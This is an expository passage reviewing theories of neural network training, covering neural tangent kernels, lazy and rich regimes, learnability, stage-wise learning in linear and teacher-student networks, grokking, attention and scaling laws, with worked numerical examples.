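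Jacot and colleagues proved this for fully connected networks of any depth, letting the layers' widths go to infinity one after another. The limiting kernel depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the size of the random starting weights and biases. Their proof requires a smooth nonlinearity, which excludes ReLU, though they doubt that the requirement is essential and used ReLU in their experiments. In one experiment with networks of depth 4, the kernel visibly grew over 200 training steps at a width of 500 but stayed almost fixed at a width of 10,000. In another, with only four training points, the functions learned by networks of width 50 were already distributed much as the infinite-width theory predicts.

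### Lazy and rich training

Increasing width is only one way to keep a kernel constant. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) trace the effect to the scale of the output in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. They call training lazy when the loss falls a great deal while the gradients of the output hardly change. In rich training, the gradients change substantially, and so do the network's internal representations.

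A small variant of the two-weight model shows the role of scale. Let f(x) = α(ab − 1)x, start both weights at 1, and suppose the correct slope is 1.4. The output starts at zero, and training ends when ab = 1 + 1.4/α. The kernel is proportional to a² + b², which rises from 2 to 2(1 + 1.4/α) during training. This is an increase of 140% at α = 1, 14% at α = 10 and 1.4% at α = 100. When α is large, a small change in the weights is enough to reach the correct slope, so the linear approximation remains accurate throughout training.

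Chizat and colleagues prove a general version for almost any smooth model whose output starts at zero. Over a fixed training time, both the distance the weights move and the gap between the model's output and the linearised model's are of order 1/α. The result does not require depth or a large number of weights. Larger starting weights have a similar effect in many networks, as long as the starting output stays small. The standard infinite-width limit is lazy because its factor of 1/√m makes the scale of the output large relative to a single neuron's contribution.

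The regime affects what a network learns as well as how it trains. Chizat and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU student on 100-dimensional inputs labelled by a three-neuron teacher. The student's test error rose with the size of its starting weights, then levelled off at exactly the linearised model's error. In a two-dimensional version, students with small starting weights found the directions of the teacher's neurons, while those with large ones fitted the data without finding them. Convolutional networks, the usual choice for images at the time, also did worse when trained in the lazy regime.

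How well the NTK approximates a network also depends on the step size. *Is deeper better?* (2020) reports that a network's test error approaches that of the corresponding NTK when the step size is small enough, while larger steps lead to feature learning. In one comparison, a seven-layer network beat a one-layer network at small step sizes, but the one-layer network won when each had its best step size. Using the NTK to predict which depth generalises better would therefore have given the wrong answer for networks trained with a tuned step size, as they usually are in practice.

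### Which functions need few examples

For kernel regression itself, the theory can say in detail what a given amount of data will teach. Over a given distribution of inputs, one can write the kernel as

K(x, x′) = Σᵢ μᵢ φᵢ(x)φᵢ(x′).

The functions φᵢ are the kernel's eigenfunctions, or modes, and the numbers μᵢ are their eigenvalues. Each mode has an average square of 1, and the product of any two different modes averages to zero. For a fully connected network with inputs spaced evenly around a circle, the modes are sine waves, and slower waves mostly have larger eigenvalues. During training, the error in each mode shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to that mode's eigenvalue.

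*The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) describes the effect of data with a quantity called learnability. For a target function with an average square of 1, learnability is the average product of the target and the trained predictor. A mode's learnability is 0 without data and approaches 1 as the regression learns the mode. Without a ridge penalty, the learnabilities of all the modes add up to exactly n, the number of examples. Each new example therefore adds 1 to the total, whatever the kernel, so a kernel that makes some functions easier to learn must make others harder.

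This conservation law also leads to a formula for each mode. The predictor depends linearly on the labels, so each coefficient of the predictor is a weighted sum of the target's coefficients. Simon, Dickens and colleagues then assume that the modes behave like independent Gaussian features, an assumption of the same kind as the Gaussian equivalence in the previous section. Averaged over training sets, the cross-terms between modes vanish, and the regression recovers each mode's coefficient multiplied by its learnability,

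Lᵢ = μᵢ/(μᵢ + k).

The constant k is the same for every mode, and the number of examples fixes it:

n = Σᵢ μᵢ/(μᵢ + k) + λ/k,

where λ is the ridge penalty. Modes with eigenvalues far above k are almost fully learned, and those far below it are hardly learned at all. If the target has coefficients vᵢ and the labels contain no noise, the average test error is

E = n/(n − Σⱼ Lⱼ²) · Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ².

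The sum measures what the regression has failed to learn. The factor in front is always above 1 and measures overfitting. In plain linear regression with p equally strong features and n > p examples, k is zero, every learnability is 1 and the factor is n/(n − p). This factor causes the double-descent peak described in the previous section.

Suppose that a kernel has ten strong modes with eigenvalue 1 and a thousand weak ones with eigenvalue 0.001, and that there is no ridge penalty. Setting k = 0.1 gives

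n = 10 · 1/1.1 + 1,000 · 0.001/0.101 = 9.1 + 9.9,

or about 19 examples. Each strong mode then has a learnability of 0.91 and each weak one 0.01. Although the weak modes take up more than half of the budget, it is spread so thinly among them that none is learned. Together they act almost like a ridge penalty of 1 on the strong modes. The table gives the results for other sample sizes. Its last two columns show the test error when the target is a single strong mode or a single weak one.

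| Examples | k | Learnability, strong | Learnability, weak | Test error, strong target | Test error, weak target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.75 |
| 101 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.0001 | 1.01 |
| 510 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.000002 | 0.51 |

A predictor that always outputs zero has a test error of 1. Regression on 19 examples does worse than this on a weak target, because it fits the labels using the strong modes. Simon, Dickens and colleagues show that this happens at small n for any mode with an eigenvalue below a threshold, about 0.45 in this example. They confirmed the effect in trained networks.

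Parity is the extreme case of a weak mode. The NTK of a fully connected network is rotation-invariant, meaning that rotating both inputs together leaves its value unchanged. For such a kernel on strings of d bits, with d odd, the parity of all the bits is the least learnable of 2^(d−1) modes. The learnabilities of these modes sum to at most n, so the learnability of parity is at most n/2^(d−1). With 21 bits, reducing the test error to 0.25 takes at least 524,288 examples. In this theory, a function is simple if it lies in modes with large eigenvalues, regardless of the length of the program that computes it.

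### Predictions and measurements

The test-error formula is older than the idea of learnability. According to Simon, Dickens and colleagues, Sollich derived it for Gaussian process regression in 2001, and Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan linked it to the NTK in 2020. Simon, Dickens and colleagues added a simpler derivation and tests on real networks, most of which had four hidden layers of 500 ReLU neurons. The targets were modes on a circle, a sphere and a cube of bit strings, along with pairs of classes from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Predicted learnability and test error closely matched the measurements in every case. They also varied the width from infinity down to 20 on strings of eight bits, and the predictions remained informative down to a width of about 50.

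These results are impressive for a theory of infinite width, but the conditions favoured it. Many of the targets were the kernel's own modes, and the experimenters subtracted each network's starting output. Networks trained with larger step sizes tended to match the theory less well, as one would expect if larger steps lead out of the lazy regime. For larger models, the experimenters cite work by Wei and co-authors, who found excellent agreement between similar equations and kernel regression on CIFAR-100, using kernels taken from residual networks. That result supports the formula as a theory of kernel regression, but it does not test whether kernel regression predicts what the network itself would learn.

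Nakkiran and co-authors found that a network stopped after a given number of steps performs about equally well whatever the size of its training set, unless the set is so small that the network has already fitted it. The same theory accounts for this. As the first section explained, stopping at time τ acts much like a ridge penalty of n/τ. In the example above, with τ = 10, the equation gives k = 0.104 for 510 examples and k = 0.100 for 5,100. The weak modes have a learnability of about 0.01 in both cases, so ten times as much data makes almost no difference. Without early stopping, 510 examples would bring k down to 0.001.

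Simon, Dickens and colleagues found the same pattern in a residual network trained on CIFAR-10 and in kernel regression on MNIST. The two experiments used different data, so the match is only in the shape of the curves.

Even where the kernel predicts the error poorly, it may still predict which tasks are harder. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) measures how well a target function aligns with the NTK before training, which is roughly how much of the function lies in modes with large eigenvalues. Across a varied set of tasks, this alignment was a good guide to their relative difficulty for deep networks.

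*Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* describes a smaller test that went less well. The test trained a three-layer network on five data points and used the kernel to work out which values were most probable at other inputs. The first few checks looked right, but in later ones the most probable values were far from the trained network's output, and the authors suspected a mistake in the theory or the code. They also doubt that the method can reveal much about alignment yet, because nobody knows how to express a property such as deceptiveness in terms of a kernel's modes.

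### Extending the theory to classification

The derivation above uses squared error, but classifiers and language models usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. A softmax function turns the network's raw outputs, called logits, into probabilities. The loss reaches zero only when the correct label has a probability of exactly 1, which requires an infinite logit. The logits therefore keep growing during training, and the weights eventually move too far from their starting values for the linear approximation to hold, even in a very wide network.

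Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* that either a penalty (β/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² on the distance from the starting weights or label smoothing prevents this. Label smoothing gives every class a positive target probability, so finite logits can fit the targets. In both cases they treat the softmax as part of the loss and linearise only the logits. The gap between the logits and their linearised version then shrinks roughly like 1/√m as the width m grows.

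With a penalty, the trained logits g satisfy

g(x) = f₀(x) − (1/β) Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(softmax(g(xᵢ)) − pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the list of target probabilities for example i. As in regression, each training error contributes in proportion to the kernel. But g now appears on both sides, so finding it requires solving a nonlinear equation. Take two classes, described by a single logit that starts at 0, and one training example whose kernel value with itself is 1. A penalty of β = 0.1 gives a logit of 1.63 and a probability of 0.84 for the correct class. With β = 0.01 these become 3.36 and 0.97, and with no penalty the logit grows forever.

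Plenk and colleagues can also sample the predictions of an infinitely wide network without training one. Their samples closely matched the results of retraining a network from many random starts. The theorem removes an obstacle to applying the NTK to classifiers, but it describes networks that stay lazy and doesn't establish whether practical classifiers do.

### What fixed features cannot do

The main objection to kernel regression as a stand-in is that its features never change. In a lazy network, a neuron cannot become a detector for curves or dogs' noses during training, so any such detector must already exist in the random starting network. Researchers have found neurons that acquired such functions in training, so critics argue that the kernel omits something essential. Fixed features have two consequences that theorists can check, one for how much data a network needs and one for transfer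 learning, where training on one task helps with another.

A kernel can greatly overstate the data needed to learn a function. Suppose the label depends only on the parity of three bits out of 100. There are 161,700 ways to choose three bits, and a rotation-invariant kernel gives the parity of every choice the same eigenvalue. They therefore all have the same learnability, which is at most n/161,700 by the conservation law, so reaching a learnability of one half takes at least 80,850 examples. A learner that had identified the three relevant bits would have only eight cases left to learn.

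In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) compared convolutional networks with their NTKs at telling dogs from horses in a large set of realistic synthetic images. They used the same scaling and optimiser for the networks and the NTKs, so that all the methods would agree at infinite width. Test error fell roughly as n^(−b), where n is the number of training examples. The exponent b was 0.307 for the network, 0.213 for the infinite-width NTK and 0.185 for the NTK of the actual network at the start of training. At these rates, halving the error takes about 10 times as much data for the network, 26 times for the infinite-width NTK and 42 times for the finite-width NTK.

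The network kept its advantage when the experimenters changed the width, the step size or the optimiser. Tripling the step size raised its exponent to 0.333, and cutting the step size to a tenth lowered it to 0.262. Both exponents remained above the kernel's 0.213, and the changes fit the idea that smaller steps make training lazier. The most telling result was that, with a fixed number of training images, the networks first improved as they grew wider and then got worse, approaching the error of the infinite-width kernel. The theorem is correct, but the infinite-width limit it describes performs worse than networks of ordinary width. Vyas and colleagues point out that the theorem applies when the width far exceeds the number of training examples, whereas in practice the width is usually far smaller.

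These results do not necessarily contradict the close match that Simon, Dickens and colleagues found. Two learning curves can be close at one sample size and still have different slopes, so Vyas and colleagues compare exponents instead of individual errors. Vyas and colleagues also used convolutional networks, and their targets were natural categories rather than modes of the kernel.

The kernel's failure at transfer learning follows from the formula for f_∞. Learning a first task leaves a linearised network's kernel unchanged, so the only trace of that task is a different starting function f₀. These fixed features can transfer knowledge only when the two tasks use them in the same way. Suppose a linear model with two weights has learned the function x₁ + x₂ and must now learn −x₁ − x₂ from a single example, with input (1, 0) and label −1. Gradient flow changes only the first weight, taking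 the weights from (1, 1) to (−1, 1), at a squared distance of 4 from the correct weights (−1, −1). Starting from zero, it would have ended at (−1, 0), at a squared distance of 1, so the first task did harm. A model that had learned the sum x₁ + x₂ as a feature, and now had to fit only its coefficient, would have learned the second task exactly.

Readers of *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* debated how much feature learning matters. One argued that neurons that detect dogs' noses surely help to classify dogs, and that it would be a strange coincidence if learned features helped in pre-training but not on a single task. Another replied that a theory of generalisation need not describe a network's inner parts. Bayesian inference only reweights hypotheses, so it has no feature learning, but it could in principle generalise exactly as networks do. On this view, networks might simply have a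 slightly better prior than the NTK.

The reply is right that one can predict a network's outputs without describing its neurons, but measurements by Vyas and colleagues are evidence against a better fixed kernel being enough. They trained a network on up to about a million images, extracted its NTK afterwards and used that kernel to fit 500 images. The kernel kept improving as the original training set grew. When they instead extracted the kernel after training on a fixed number of images, its exponent stayed below the network's. The kernel also improved through most of training. A suitable description must therefore let the similarity between inputs depend on the labels seen so far, which a Bayesian prior can do only if it is not Gaussian. Adding higher-order terms to the expansion around the starting weights did not close the gap either.

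### An infinite width that learns features

Defenders of infinite-width theory can reply that the fault lies in the scaling. Chizat and colleagues consider two-layer networks with a general factor in front of the sum over m neurons. If the factor shrinks more slowly than 1/m, as 1/√m does, training becomes lazy as the width grows. At exactly 1/m it need not. The output then changes by about 1 only if the average neuron also changes by about 1, since

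m · (1/m) · 1 = 1.

Under mean-field scaling, each neuron in a network of 10,000 moves about a hundred times as far during training as it would under the standard scaling. The neurons can rotate towards the directions that matter for the labels, however wide the network is. Networks can therefore learn features even in the infinite-width (mean-field) limit, and the argument that very wide networks must behave like kernels holds only for particular scalings.

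The 1/m scaling gives up most of what made the kernel useful. Under this scaling, a partial differential equation describes how the distribution of the neurons' weights changes during training. Each neuron moves in response to the network's errors, which depend on all the other neurons, so the equation is nonlinear and generally has no closed-form solution. Earlier work cited by Chizat and colleagues shows that training reaches the lowest possible loss if the network starts with sufficiently varied neurons. This result covers how well the network fits its training objective, but not which function it learns from a few examples. The kernel changes with the labels, so its initial eigenvalues no longer determine how learnable each mode is. Greg Yang extended the feature-learning limit to deep networks, but it takes so much computation that his experiments covered only networks with very few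 layers or with linear activations.

This limit also may not describe the networks in the experiments above. Vyas and colleagues used the standard scaling throughout, and their networks learned features because their width was finite. A theory of those networks would have to cover training sets with far more examples than a layer has neurons, which they leave as an open question.

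## Solvable networks that learn features

During training, a network's loss often stays nearly flat for a long time, drops quickly and then flattens again, and the network may gain a new ability at each drop. Kernel regression does little to explain this pattern, because its features never change and the error in every mode starts to shrink as soon as training begins. This section covers models whose weights multiply each other, so progress on each part of the task is slow until the network has learned some of it. These models can be solved only for special data and usually only for special starting weights.

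### A linear network that learns in stages

The two-weight model f(x) = abx from the first section learns a single number, whose value follows an S-curve during training. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) showed in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* that a two-layer linear network can behave like many such models learning in parallel.

The network computes W₂W₁x. Let C be the average of yxᵀ, a matrix that records how each output correlates with each input. Suppose the inputs are whitened, meaning that each has variance 1 and no two are correlated. Gradient flow then gives

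τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁) and τ dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ,

where τ sets the unit of time. The singular value decomposition splits C into modes. Each mode links one direction among the inputs to one direction among the outputs, and its singular value s measures the strength of the link.

Now suppose that the starting weights are aligned with these modes. The first layer sends each input direction to a hidden direction of its own, the second layer sends that on to the matching output direction, and both do so with the same small weight c. The modes then never mix, and each obeys τ dc/dt = c(s − c²). Writing a for the product c², which is how much of the mode the network has learned, gives

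τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

If a starts at a₀, the solution is

a(t) = s/(1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st/τ)),

and the network has learned half of the mode at time (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1).

If two modes with s = 4 and s = 1 both start from a₀ = 0.001, the network has learned half of the strong mode at 1.04τ but less than 1% of the weak one. It learns half of the weak mode only at 3.45τ. A one-layer network instead obeys τ da/dt = s − a and, starting from zero, learns half of each mode at 0.69τ. The order therefore comes from the second layer, even though that layer adds nothing to what the network can represent.

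Smaller starting weights make the stages more distinct. Setting a₀ = 0.000001 roughly doubles both waits, to 1.90τ and 6.91τ, but each rise takes as long as before. Between the two rises, the network sits near a saddle point, where the gradient is almost zero although the loss could still fall. This sequence of plateaus and drops is usually called *saddle-to-saddle dynamics*.

*Précis of Deep linear neural networks*, Saxe's summary of his thesis, applies the theory to how children learn about categories. A small data set of the same kind might contain a bird, a fish, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own. The mode shared by all four has singular value √7, the mode separating animals from plants has √3, and the modes separating bird from fish and oak from rose each have 1. Starting from a₀ = 0.001, the network is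 halfway through learning these modes at 1.49τ, 2.15τ and 3.45τ respectively, so it learns broad distinctions before fine ones.

The same ordering may help a network ignore noise. Suppose chance correlations in the training data add a weak mode with s = 0.2. By time 6τ, the two-layer network has learned about 5% of it, while a one-layer network has learned more than 99%. Simon and colleagues report the hypothesis that a preference for strong modes improves generalisation in this way. This helps only when the signal is stronger than the noise, and a rare but real distinction can be as weak as a chance correlation.

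In simulations by Saxe and colleagues, linear networks closely followed the theoretical curves. Tanh networks could follow them too, though how well depended on the task.

### Correlated inputs and untidy starting weights

Real inputs are rarely whitened; neighbouring pixels in a photograph, for example, tend to have similar brightness. With an input covariance Σ, the error term becomes C − W₂W₁Σ, and the modes interact unless Σ and C share axes. Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics*, solve a case where one direction has a larger variance than the others. The network has one output, y = β·x, and small starting weights. Training then reduces to two variables. The weights first grow along Σβ, the direction of the correlation between inputs and output, and then turn towards the correct direction β.

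In Watanabe and colleagues' main simulation, the special direction has 21 times the variance of the others, and its overlap with β is 0.3. The network first grows along a direction 64° away from β. This growth still removes 71% of the loss, and the slower turn towards β removes the rest. The network therefore goes through a stage in which its answer is partly wrong, which the whitened model does not predict. They cite earlier work suggesting that an exact solution is largely unattainable for general covariances.

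The assumption of aligned starting weights has held up better. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, keep the inputs whitened but start one layer at zero and the other at small random weights. They find that training aligns the weights before the loss visibly changes.

The equations show how this can happen. While the weights are tiny, the product W₂W₁ is negligible, and each mode's part of the weights grows as e^(st/τ). After a time τ, the part for s = 4 has grown 55-fold and the part for s = 1 less than threefold. If both started at 0.0001, the network's output is still close to zero, but its weights already point mostly along the strong mode.

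Martin and colleagues show that a mode of strength s emerges at a time of about ln(1/ρ)/(2s), where ρ is the squared scale of the starting weights, up to a constant. This agrees with the aligned formula. When the numbers of inputs, hidden neurons and outputs are all very large, the separate drops in the loss merge into a smooth decline as the network learns strong modes first and weak ones later. So even this network's loss need not fall abruptly. The analysis covers how the network fits its training data, but not generalisation.

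Large starting weights can remove the stages altogether, depending on the balance between layers. In the two-weight model, the difference between the squared weights stays at its starting value, λ. Their product p therefore obeys

τ dp/dt = √(λ² + 4p²)(s − p).

At λ = 0 this is the S-curve equation. When λ is much larger than s, the square root barely changes, so p approaches s exponentially, as in the lazy regime. Almost all the change is then in the smaller weight. Saxe proved more generally that weaker layers change more during learning than stronger ones. *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024), among other papers, solves whole networks with as many outputs as inputs, provided that the two layers differ by the same λ in every hidden direction. When λ is small, such networks learn in stages even when their initial weights are large.

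Other work relaxes the remaining assumptions by giving up a formula for every weight. *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (2025) predicts the loss curve of linear networks of any depth from random starting weights, using equations for correlation and response functions, which track how the network's state at one time relates to its state at another. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adds the noise that comes from training on small batches. Learning still happens in stages, and the noise along a mode peaks before the network has fully learned that mode. Theorists have proved much less about nonlinear networks. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists stage-wise learning over a whole training run, especially in deeper networks, as an open problem.

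### Emergence, neural collapse and grokking

Nam and colleagues argue that the feedback between layers explains several puzzles about nonlinear networks. They want researchers to work out its consequences fully before turning to the role of nonlinear activations. Their evidence is stronger for some puzzles than for others.

The evidence on emergence comes from the parity puzzle experiment described in the first section, in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024). Each of the five puzzles was to find the parity of three bits out of 32, and the kth most common puzzle appeared with frequency proportional to k^(−1.6). In the solvable model, the time it takes to learn a skill is inversely proportional to the skill's frequency, so the second skill should take 3.0 times as long as the first, and the fifth 13.1 times as long.

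A real network needs time to discover a parity function, so Nam, Fonseca and colleagues measured the delay on a single skill and slowed the whole model by the resulting factor of 22. The factor cancels when one skill's waiting time is divided by another's, so the predicted ratios don't depend on that measurement. The ratios held in a two-layer network, and a transformer gave an equivalent result.

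Abrupt improvement can also have other causes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes controlled experiments by Singh and co-authors on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. Many heads developed a copying behaviour gradually, and their combined contributions produced a sharp change in the whole network. The choice of score can also exaggerate a change. If an answer needs ten correct steps, raising the accuracy of each step from 80% to 95% increases the share of fully correct answers from 11% to 60%. A jump in a language model's test score is therefore weak evidence for S-curves inside it.

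Late in the training of image classifiers, the features of all images in a class converge to a single vector in the last layer before the output, and the vectors of different classes spread out evenly. This is called neural collapse. The standard explanation treats the features as free parameters trained together with the final weights, which makes the problem a two-layer linear network. If the layers start small, they stay balanced, so the features end up with no more independent directions than the final weights have, which is at most ten when there are ten classes.

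This explains why the features have low dimension, and Nam and colleagues cite theorems for the even spacing. But because the model treats the features as free variables, it leaves out the images. It would predict the same collapse for random labels, so it cannot show whether collapse helps a classifier label new images.

Grokking is a rise in test accuracy long after training accuracy has become perfect. Researchers first saw it in small networks trained on tasks such as modular addition (addition on a clock face), and many suspected that something special about these tasks caused it. Nam and colleagues favour an account in which the network first fits the training data lazily, without useful features, and moves into the rich regime only later. If so, a network that starts in the rich regime should not show the delay.

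Kumar and co-authors tested this by scaling down the network's output. The delay disappeared, both for a two-layer network on handwritten digits and for a one-layer transformer on modular addition. Kunin and co-authors shortened the delay in a transformer by making the later layers' starting weights larger, which shifts learning to the earlier layers. Both groups changed the proposed cause and saw the effect change, which is stronger evidence than a curve of the right shape. Their results show that the starting scale controls the delay in these networks, but not that a linear network describes the features that eventually solve the task.

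*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) objects that saddle-to-saddle learning applies most directly to early training and to simple, low-dimensional problems. It cites work that explains grokking as a phase transition, in which very many weights reorganise together, rather than as a step from one saddle to the next. Both accounts allow training to start in the lazy regime, so the output-scaling experiments do not show which is correct.

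The strongest objection to the whole position, raised in the first section, is that someone must supply the nonlinear features that a real network has to find for itself. The theory can predict when a network will acquire an already identified skill, but not which skills it will find. Nam and colleagues reply that nobody has yet found the limits of linear models, and they cite grokking as a case where the complicated explanation proved unnecessary. Their reply is a good reason to try the simple model first, but it does not answer the objection.

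### Finding one relevant direction

A model of how networks discover features has to be nonlinear in its inputs. In the simplest such model, a teacher gives each input x the label y = g(u·x), which depends on x only through its component along a single direction u. The student is a single neuron that computes g(w·x). The vectors u and w have length 1, and the entries of x are independent standard Gaussians. The function g is built into the student, so it only has to learn the direction u.

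With Gaussian inputs, u·x and w·x are jointly Gaussian, and their correlation is the overlap m = w·u. Every average over the inputs therefore depends only on m, however many inputs there are. Saad and Solla developed this approach in 1995 for students with several neurons. With three student neurons and three teacher neurons, nine overlaps between student and teacher and six among the student's own neurons describe the state of training. The equations for how these overlaps change become exact when the number of inputs is very large, the steps are correspondingly small and training uses each example only once.

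For the one-neuron student, the equation takes a few lines. Write g as a sum of c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + c₃h₃ and so on, where h₁(z) = z, h₂(z) = (z² − 1)/√2 and h₃(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6 are the first Hermite polynomials. The average of hⱼ(w·x)hₖ(u·x) is mᵏ when j = k and zero otherwise, so half the average squared error is c₁²(1 − m) + c₂²(1 − m²) + c₃²(1 − m³) + …. Gradient flow that keeps w at length 1 then gives

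dm/dt = (1 − m²)(c₁² + 2c₂²m + 3c₃²m² + …).

A random starting vector has an overlap m with u of about 0.1 in 100 dimensions and about 0.01 in 10,000. If g has a linear part, the term c₁² makes the overlap grow immediately. If g is purely quadratic, growth is proportional to m, and m² follows the S-curve of the linear network, reaching one half at time 1.15 in 100 dimensions and 2.30 in 10,000. If g is purely cubic, growth is proportional to m², and the time m² takes to reach one half rises from 3.1 to 33, assuming a positive starting overlap. A long plateau can therefore mean that there is no simple sign of the right feature yet.

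The quadratic case also complicates the argument of Nam and colleagues, because this student has only one layer of trained weights but learns along the same curve as a two-layer network. They could reply that squaring multiplies weights together, which creates the same feedback. If so, the feedback does not need layers, and one cannot tell from an S-curve whether the layers or the nonlinearity caused it.

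### Samples for a network and for a kernel

A target with both a linear and a cubic part shows how much data a learned feature can save. Take 100 Gaussian inputs and the label

y = (h₁(u·x) + h₃(u·x))/√2.

Train a two-layer ReLU network in two stages. The first-layer weights start near zero and the biases are positive, so every neuron is active at first. The first gradient step then moves each neuron along the same line, the average of yx over the training examples. With unlimited data, this average is exactly 0.707u. With n examples, chance adds a component in other directions whose squared length is about 99/n, so the squared overlap with u is roughly

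m² = 0.5/(0.5 + 99/n).

In the second stage, the network fits a function of that one direction. If it finds the best such function, the test error is 1 − (m² + m⁶)/2.

A rotation-invariant kernel cannot single out a direction in this way. In 100 dimensions, it treats 171,600 independent cubic functions alike, and they make up 97% of the target's cubic part. By the conservation law from the previous section, the learnability of each is at most n/171,600, so the kernel's test error cannot fall below the values in the last column.

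| Examples | Squared overlap with u | Network's test error | Lowest possible kernel error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| 100,000 | 0.998 | 0.004 | 0.08 |

The kernel needs at least 85,800 examples to learn those cubic functions halfway, while the network learns the direction almost exactly after 10,000. The number of examples required grows in proportion to the number of inputs for the network, and with the cube of that number for the kernel. Simon and colleagues cite several proofs that nonlinear networks need fewer examples than kernels on targets of this type.

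The example makes learning easier in some respects. It trains the layers one after the other, and the table assumes a perfect fit in the second stage. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) lists layer-by-layer training among the simplifications that theories of stage-wise learning often need, along with linear activations and uncorrelated inputs. The example also depends on the linear part of the label, because without it the average of yx is zero and the first step learns nothing.

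The result depends most on the assumption that the inputs are Gaussian, which guarantees that the average of yx points along u. If the inputs are correlated, the average points along Σu instead, as in the linear network that Watanabe and colleagues solved. The result can also fail for non-Gaussian inputs with the same covariance. Suppose the label is x₁², the square of the first input. A student can learn this from Gaussian inputs. If every input is instead +1 or −1 with equal probability, the means and covariances are unchanged, but x₁² always equals 1, so there is nothing to learn. The Gaussian equivalence that justified linear regression in an earlier section therefore does not automatically apply to networks that learn features.

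### Several directions

When a target depends on more than one direction, finding one can be a condition for finding the next. Let z₁ and z₂ be the inputs' components along two perpendicular directions, u₁ and u₂, and let

y = z₁ + z₁z₂.

For the label y = z₁ + z₁z₂, the average of yx is u₁, so the first gradient step from small weights has no component along u₂. Once some neurons respond to z₁, the gradient also contains averages such as that of yz₁x, which equals u₂, so the network can learn the second direction. If the label were z₁z₂ alone, the first step would find neither direction.

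This explanation of stages differs from the one in the linear network, where the modes are independent and the weak ones take longer to learn. In this example, learning the second feature depends on having learned the first, however strong the second is. The two explanations predict different outcomes if someone removes the early skill from the training data. The linear network would still learn the later skill at the usual time, while the two-direction model would learn it late or not at all.

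Students with several neurons can also stall because the neurons are too similar. Two neurons with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. If they start almost identical, the loss can plateau until the difference grows enough for each neuron to specialise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests that attention heads may specialise in a similar way, but notes that nobody has fully established the link to saddle-to-saddle dynamics in realistic transformers.

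### Quadratic activations

Most teacher–student equations cover only a few directions. Networks with quadratic activations are an exception and a main focus of recent work. Simon and colleagues cite four papers from 2025 that together derive exact large-size errors, training dynamics and scaling laws for them. Martin and colleagues point to further work up to 2026 in which the number of neurons grows with the number of inputs, so the network learns a very large number of features at once.

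These networks are tractable because a sum of squares (w₁·x)² + (w₂·x)² + … equals xᵀMx, where M is the matrix WWᵀ built from the weights. The student therefore only has to match the teacher's matrix A. If both outputs have their averages subtracted and the inputs are Gaussian, the average squared error is exactly 2‖A − M‖², twice the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the matrices. When the student's weights line up with A's eigenvectors, training on half this error gives, for each eigenvalue α of A and the matching eigenvalue μ of M,

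dμ/dt = 8μ(α − μ).

This is the same equation as for the linear network, although the student now computes a nonlinear function. The student learns the directions with the largest eigenvalues first.

The formula for the error relies on the Gaussian assumption because it involves averages of products of four inputs. The covariance determines these averages for Gaussian inputs, but not for real data. In the example with inputs of +1 and −1, the diagonal entries of M have no effect on the error. A quadratic activation also limits each neuron to products of two inputs, so this model could not solve the parity puzzles with three relevant bits.

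### Attention

Theorists make attention solvable by removing the softmax, which normally turns the scores between positions in a text into weights that add up to 1. *Alternating Gradient Flows* derives stage-wise learning from one theory for fully connected linear networks and for transformers made only of this linear attention. The theory describes training as alternating between slow periods, in which inactive neurons settle into a direction, and fast ones, in which active neurons lower the loss.

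A simplified example shows why attention might learn in stages. Each prompt contains many pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) that follow yᵢ = β·xᵢ, then a new input x whose label the model must predict. The weights β change from prompt to prompt, so the model must infer them from the pairs. Linear attention can do this by computing the average of yᵢxᵢ over the prompt. If the inputs have variance v along a given axis, the component of this average on that axis approaches v times the component of β, so the model must multiply it by 1/v to recover β.

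Suppose that the multiplier p for each axis is a product of two equal weights, and that β has independent components of variance 1. Gradient flow on half the average squared error then gives

dp/dt = 2v²p(1 − vp).

Starting from p = 0.001, the model gets halfway to the right multiplier at time 0.78 on an axis with v = 2 and at time 3.45 on an axis with v = 1. It learns to use the directions in which the inputs vary most before the others.

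This model assumes that the pairs are independent and the prompt is long, so a known covariance can replace the average over the prompt. Words in a text depend on one another and on their order, and a prompt may mention a relevant fact only once. Softmax attention can pick out that one position, whereas this model spreads its attention over all the examples. The model therefore explains how a network might learn to average evidence, but it doesn't explain how a network learns to look something up.

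### Scaling laws

The loss of large models falls smoothly as a power of training time, data or size, which seems to conflict with learning in abrupt stages. The parity model of Nam, Fonseca and colleagues shows how both can be true. Let skill k have a frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)). The wait for it is then proportional to k^(α+1), so by time T the model has learned roughly the first T^(1/(α+1)) skills. The loss that remains is the total frequency of the others, which falls as

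L ∝ T^(−α/(α+1)).

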